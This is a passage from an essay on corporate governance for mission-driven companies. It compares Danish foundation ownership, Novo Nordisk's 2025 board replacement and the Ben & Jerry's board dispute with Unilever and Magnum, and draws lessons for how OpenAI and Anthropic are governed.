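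A contract could fix much of this without a new law. The auditor could report to the independent directors and the chief executive at the same time, and only those directors could end the contract. If the company left a serious finding unanswered for 60 days, the auditor could send it to California's attorney general, giving the office a reason to investigate, which it usually lacks. Companies would worry about revealing security flaws, so the auditor might publish only that a serious finding remained open. Companies may still refuse these terms, but one that wants the public to believe its audits has some reason to accept them.

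## The record of foundation-owned companies and independent mission boards

Attorneys general and auditors usually step in after something has gone wrong, so a mission depends first on whoever controls the company. Nonprofit control of AI developers is too new to have much of a record, but Danish foundations have controlled large companies for far longer. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882. The American ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's has had a weaker arrangement since 2000, when a merger contract created an independent board to protect its social mission.

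### How a Danish foundation owns a company

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in an ordinary company. Typically, a founder near the end of a career gives it the shares and can never take them back. The founder writes the foundation's charter and picks its first board. After that, board members usually choose their own successors, although some charters reserve seats for the founder's family or let an outside body decide. For example, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. The foundation uses its votes to elect the company's directors.

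Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, according to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018). The foundations' directors earn a fixed fee averaging about $13,000 a year and rarely if ever own shares in the company. Shareholders cannot vote them out, and no rival can buy the company without their consent. Jensen and Meckling's theory would predict wasteful management, because these directors lose almost nothing when the company does badly.

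A government agency, the Foundation Authority, supervises the foundations. It can demand any information from a foundation and appoint an outside auditor or lawyer to investigate (Thomsen, 2018, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*). Foundations need its approval to change their charters or to take unusual decisions that might endanger their purpose. It can replace a board but rarely does, and it cannot intervene in business decisions that are merely bad. Private parties generally have no standing to sue over mismanagement.

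Many of these charters put the company first and charity second. The Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint maker, must secure its companies' future and may give to good causes only "in so far as this purpose is fulfilled". Profit therefore serves the foundation's main purpose. An AI charity, by contrast, may have to make its company earn less, for instance by delaying a model. The Danish record contains little evidence about how well foundations do that.

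### Survival, leadership and performance

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 other Danish companies between 2003 and 2012. They estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies survived past the age of 40, compared with 10% of the others.

This comparison overstates the advantage of foundation ownership. Founders often create a foundation some 30 years after starting the company, so a company that failed after ten years never had the chance to become foundation-owned. A fairer comparison includes only companies that reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned ones no longer existed, compared with 80% of the others.

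Even this gap may partly reflect founders' choices, since they may create foundations mainly for companies they expect to last. The study also counted many mergers and sales as failures to survive, and foundations often refuse to sell. Foundation-owned companies had no clear advantage over family-owned ones in avoiding closure or sale. The figures also provide little evidence about young companies. OpenAI is about 11 years old and Anthropic is five, ages at which most foundation-owned companies were still under their founders.

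Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies also lost fewer senior managers, about seven fewer a year per 100 companies after adjusting for size, profitability and the number of managers. The difference disappeared after a year of losses, which suggests that foundations respond to poor results. The data did not show whether managers resigned or were dismissed.

Studies of financial performance have found mixed results. In one that Thomsen reviews, covering 2000 to 2012, large foundation-owned companies earned higher returns on their assets than other large companies, while small ones earned lower returns than other small companies. Sales at the foundation-owned companies also grew more slowly, by 4.8% a year compared with 6.7%. At those rates, sales of $100 million would grow over 12 years to about $176 million at a foundation-owned company and $218 million at another company.

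The best evidence on selection effects comes from companies that changed owners. Johan Kuhn and Thomsen compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not, and found no significant effect on performance. This weakens the prediction that companies decline without profit-seeking owners, but gives little support to the idea that a foundation makes a company better run.

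### How far the two boards should overlap

Foundations differ greatly in how closely they are tied to the companies they own. Hansmann and Thomsen studied these differences at 110 foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. At 39% of them, the company's board and the foundation's board overlapped completely. Companies with no more than two of their directors on the foundation's board earned 6.4% on their assets, compared with 3.8% for those with more.

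Returns were highest with limited overlap rather than complete separation, where company directors made up no more than a quarter of the foundation's board. That meant one or two people on a typical board of six. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that such a board is independent but well informed. At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors (82%) also sit on the company's board.

I would not read these figures as a forecast for OpenAI. More profitable companies may more easily afford separate boards, and Hansmann and Thomsen warn against assuming that removing one overlapping director would raise returns by so much. The link between separate boards and profit was only weakly significant after accounting for other features of governance. Hansmann and Thomsen also combined board separation with five other features, such as a separate office and outside shareholders, into an index. Companies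 that scored higher in 1998 were more profitable five to ten years later, while high profits in 1998 did not predict a higher score, which is some evidence that governance affected profits and not just the reverse.

Higher-scoring companies also changed their chief executives more often, especially when profits were low. Separate boards could plausibly help in this way, because directors who took no part in a chief executive's decisions may find it easier to admit that those decisions failed.

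Denmark's foundation-owned banks did much worse. A 1988 law let savings associations become companies controlled by new foundations, and most of each foundation's board had to come from the bank's own board. Only six of 17 associations that converted survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' poor monitoring. Parliament abolished this board requirement in 2011. The banks also lacked a successful founder whose work the directors might feel bound to protect, so the overlap between boards may not have been the main cause.

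### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the company through an investment company, Novo Holdings. The foundation owns a little over a quarter of the capital, but shares with extra votes give it about 77% of the votes, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*.

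In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly, its share price had fallen sharply, and it replaced its chief executive with Mike Doustdar. Fortune (2025) reports that Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, then joined the company's board as an observer and expected to become a full director in 2026.

The foundation and the company's independent directors then disagreed about how much of the board to replace. The board wanted to add a few people with particular skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a much wider change (Nordic Life Science, *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave*, 2025). On 21 October the board announced that it and the foundation could not agree. It called a shareholders' meeting because the foundation held a majority of the votes and the company needed clarity about who would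 govern it (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). Helge Lund, the chair, decided not to stand again, as did his deputy and five other independent directors.

Sørensen mainly complained that the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market for weight-loss drugs. The outgoing directors pointed to a doubling of the company's market value, according to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026). Both could be right, since a board can oversee years of growth and then react late to a new competitor. The foundation's case for speed was reasonable in a fast-moving market, but replacing every independent director at once removed the people who knew most about the board's recent decisions.

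On 14 November shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, along with three other new directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). A fourth candidate, Mikael Dolsten, had withdrawn. Particle.news reports that the manager of Norway's oil fund abstained and that CalSTRS, a pension fund for Californian teachers, voted against the candidates. The candidates would have been elected even if every investor except the foundation had opposed them. The foundation replaced the independent directors 24 days after the dispute became public.

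The chief executive of Novo Holdings and four directors elected by employees stayed on the board. Doustdar also kept his job. This probably made the change much easier for staff to accept than Altman's dismissal from OpenAI.

The new arrangement made the foundation less independent of the company. Sørensen now chaired both boards, so the foundation's directors would have to judge their own chair's work. The share of directors who sit on both boards, which Hansmann and Thomsen measured, would barely reflect this problem. Novo Holdings appointed a new chair, Lars Green, and the foundation proposed that Sørensen chair the company only for a limited time. These steps help a little, but Green also sits on the foundation's board, which Sørensen leads.

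A year later the foundation's control was secure, but the company's leadership continued to change. In November 2026 its departing finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, accepted a job running the Lundbeck Foundation, another industrial foundation, according to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026). His move is little evidence of whether the new board is better than the old one. New medicines take many years to develop, so one year would be a poor test of the board even if sales had risen or fallen sharply.

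The dispute shows that a foundation can use its votes quickly against experienced directors and large investors. However, the foundation used them to improve the company's commercial prospects, so nobody had to choose between profit and a public mission, the choice that OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust exist to make.

### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the founders insisted on an independent board with authority to protect the brand's integrity (Fortune (2022)). The merger agreement put this board in charge of the company's social mission and let its independent directors choose their successors. Unilever ran the company's finances and operations and appointed its chief executive.

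The first big dispute began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In 2022 Unilever arranged to sell the brand's rights in Israel to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, who would keep selling there. Ben & Jerry's sued, arguing that the deal broke the merger agreement. They settled that December, and the sale to Zinger stood.

In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again, accusing it of silencing the brand's political statements. The independent directors later alleged a "coordinated effort" to strip the board of its powers, and said Unilever had forced out the brand's chief executive and the board's chair, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Unilever said the contracts allowed its actions.

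In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice-cream business into a new company, Magnum, and kept 19.9% of it. Magnum soon imposed new rules on the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. The limit removed three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined in 2008. The remaining independent directors tried to appoint a former employee, but they say Magnum blocked this (Look, *Ben & Jerry's Board Members Say Magnum Blocked Appointment of New Director*). Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that by late January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, and the last two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

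Magnum maintains that the directors had become ineligible and that it acted within its contractual rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026). Whether or not a court agrees, the episode shows a weakness in the original design, because the right to choose their successors gives directors little control if someone else can decide who is eligible.

Mittal also sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026, alleging that it had threatened to accuse her publicly of financial misconduct unless she left (Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026)). She argued that the board existed to protect the mission, and called the claim that it had to change to do so "inverted logic" (FoodNavigator's *Unilever faces defamation suit from former Ben & Jerry’s chair* (2026)). In September Magnum accused her of being "abusive,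 discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

Neither side has proved these charges. If Magnum is right about Mittal, someone needed the power to remove her, since a board that chooses its own members may tolerate a bad chair for years. But the owner was the worst party to hold that power, because the board was supposed to check the owner. The merger agreement could have given the power to an outside arbitrator.

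Financial dependence was another weakness. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that depends on the brand for funds, joined the lawsuit in March 2026. In July it said its operations were at risk unless the funding resumed, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing money (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

On 21 August a federal judge in Manhattan, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He also replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant (Mishra, 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit*). Claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). The former directors may therefore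 still win something, but the board had already been without them for seven months when he ruled.

Ten days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors with experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). No independent directors remained to choose them, so Magnum presumably had the final say. The new directors may care about the mission as much as their predecessors did, but they know what happened to the last board that fought its owner. Co-founder Ben Cohen is campaigning for Magnum to sell the brand, according to Fortune (2026).

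### Votes compared with contractual rights

| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Ben & Jerry's independent board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointments | Chooses its own members and can outvote all other shareholders on the company's board | Chose its own successors until the owner changed the eligibility rules |
| Money | Receives dividends from shares it owns | Relied on the owner's budget |
| Information | Its chair observed the company's board, and its investment company had a seat | Saw the brand's affairs, but the owner planned sales and restructuring elsewhere |
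| Enforcement | Its own votes, which took 24 days | A lawsuit, which lost most of its claims after 21 months |

These powers support one another. The Danish foundation had its own income, so it could afford advisers and survive a long dispute, and it did not need a judge to enforce its decision. The Ben & Jerry's directors had to ask a court to enforce a contract against the company's owner, which controlled the budget and claimed the right to decide who could serve on the board.

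OpenAI's Foundation is much closer to the Danish model because it appoints the company's directors and owns a valuable stake. Mark Ørberg and Ofer Eldar make this comparison in an article summarised by Copenhagen Business School, and they also contrast OpenAI with Anthropic's more mission-centred governance. The boards of OpenAI's Foundation and company overlap heavily, which is a reason to doubt that the Foundation would act against the company as readily as Novo Nordisk's did.

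Anthropic's trust falls between the two cases. It can elect most of the company's directors, which the Ben & Jerry's board never could, but it has no income of its own. The Ben & Jerry's case shows why detailed terms matter, since a rule about who may serve can weaken the trust without reducing the share of directors it elects. One of the trust's board seats, for example, requires additional approval.

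### What AI organisations lack

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a supervisor like Denmark's Foundation Authority. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's charity have many other duties, and they have no such role at Anthropic. A specialised agency would still have limits. The Danish one checks whether foundations obey their charters but does not judge their business decisions. Such an agency could be more useful for AI if a charter contained specific duties, such as commissioning an independent safety review before each release.

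Growth is a bigger difference. The companies that Hansmann and Thomsen studied earned about 5% a year on their assets before interest and tax. A company that funds its growth only from such profits needs at least 14 years to double its assets. That pace suits a brewer, and growing without outside money lets a foundation ignore investors who want something else. Thomsen and colleagues caution that foundation ownership does not suit every company, partly because the company needs enough cash to finance much of its own expansion.

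Leading AI developers cannot grow that slowly without falling behind. They depend on outside investors, who can refuse to join the next funding round. If OpenAI's Foundation halted an important model just before the company needed money, the company might have to cut research or accept harsher terms. Novo Nordisk's foundation could disregard unhappy investors partly because an established drug company does not depend on them for next year's budget.

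AI researchers can also leave more easily than the assets of an older company. Novo Nordisk keeps its factories and patents whoever sits on its board. When Ben & Jerry's co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in protest in September 2025, Unilever kept the brand and recipes and could go on making the same ice cream. OpenAI's directors had no similar assurance in 2023 that its researchers would stay.

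A foundation that replaced an AI company's directors as Novo Nordisk's did would therefore give competitors more than three weeks to recruit the company's researchers. It could act faster, but would have less time to explain itself. Employee-elected directors, as used in Denmark, are a partial answer. At an AI company, they could examine the evidence before the vote and tell their colleagues whether the reasons were sound, even if they could not reveal every detail. But they might also oppose a necessary change in order to protect the value of employees' shares, so it would be safer to keep them in the minority.
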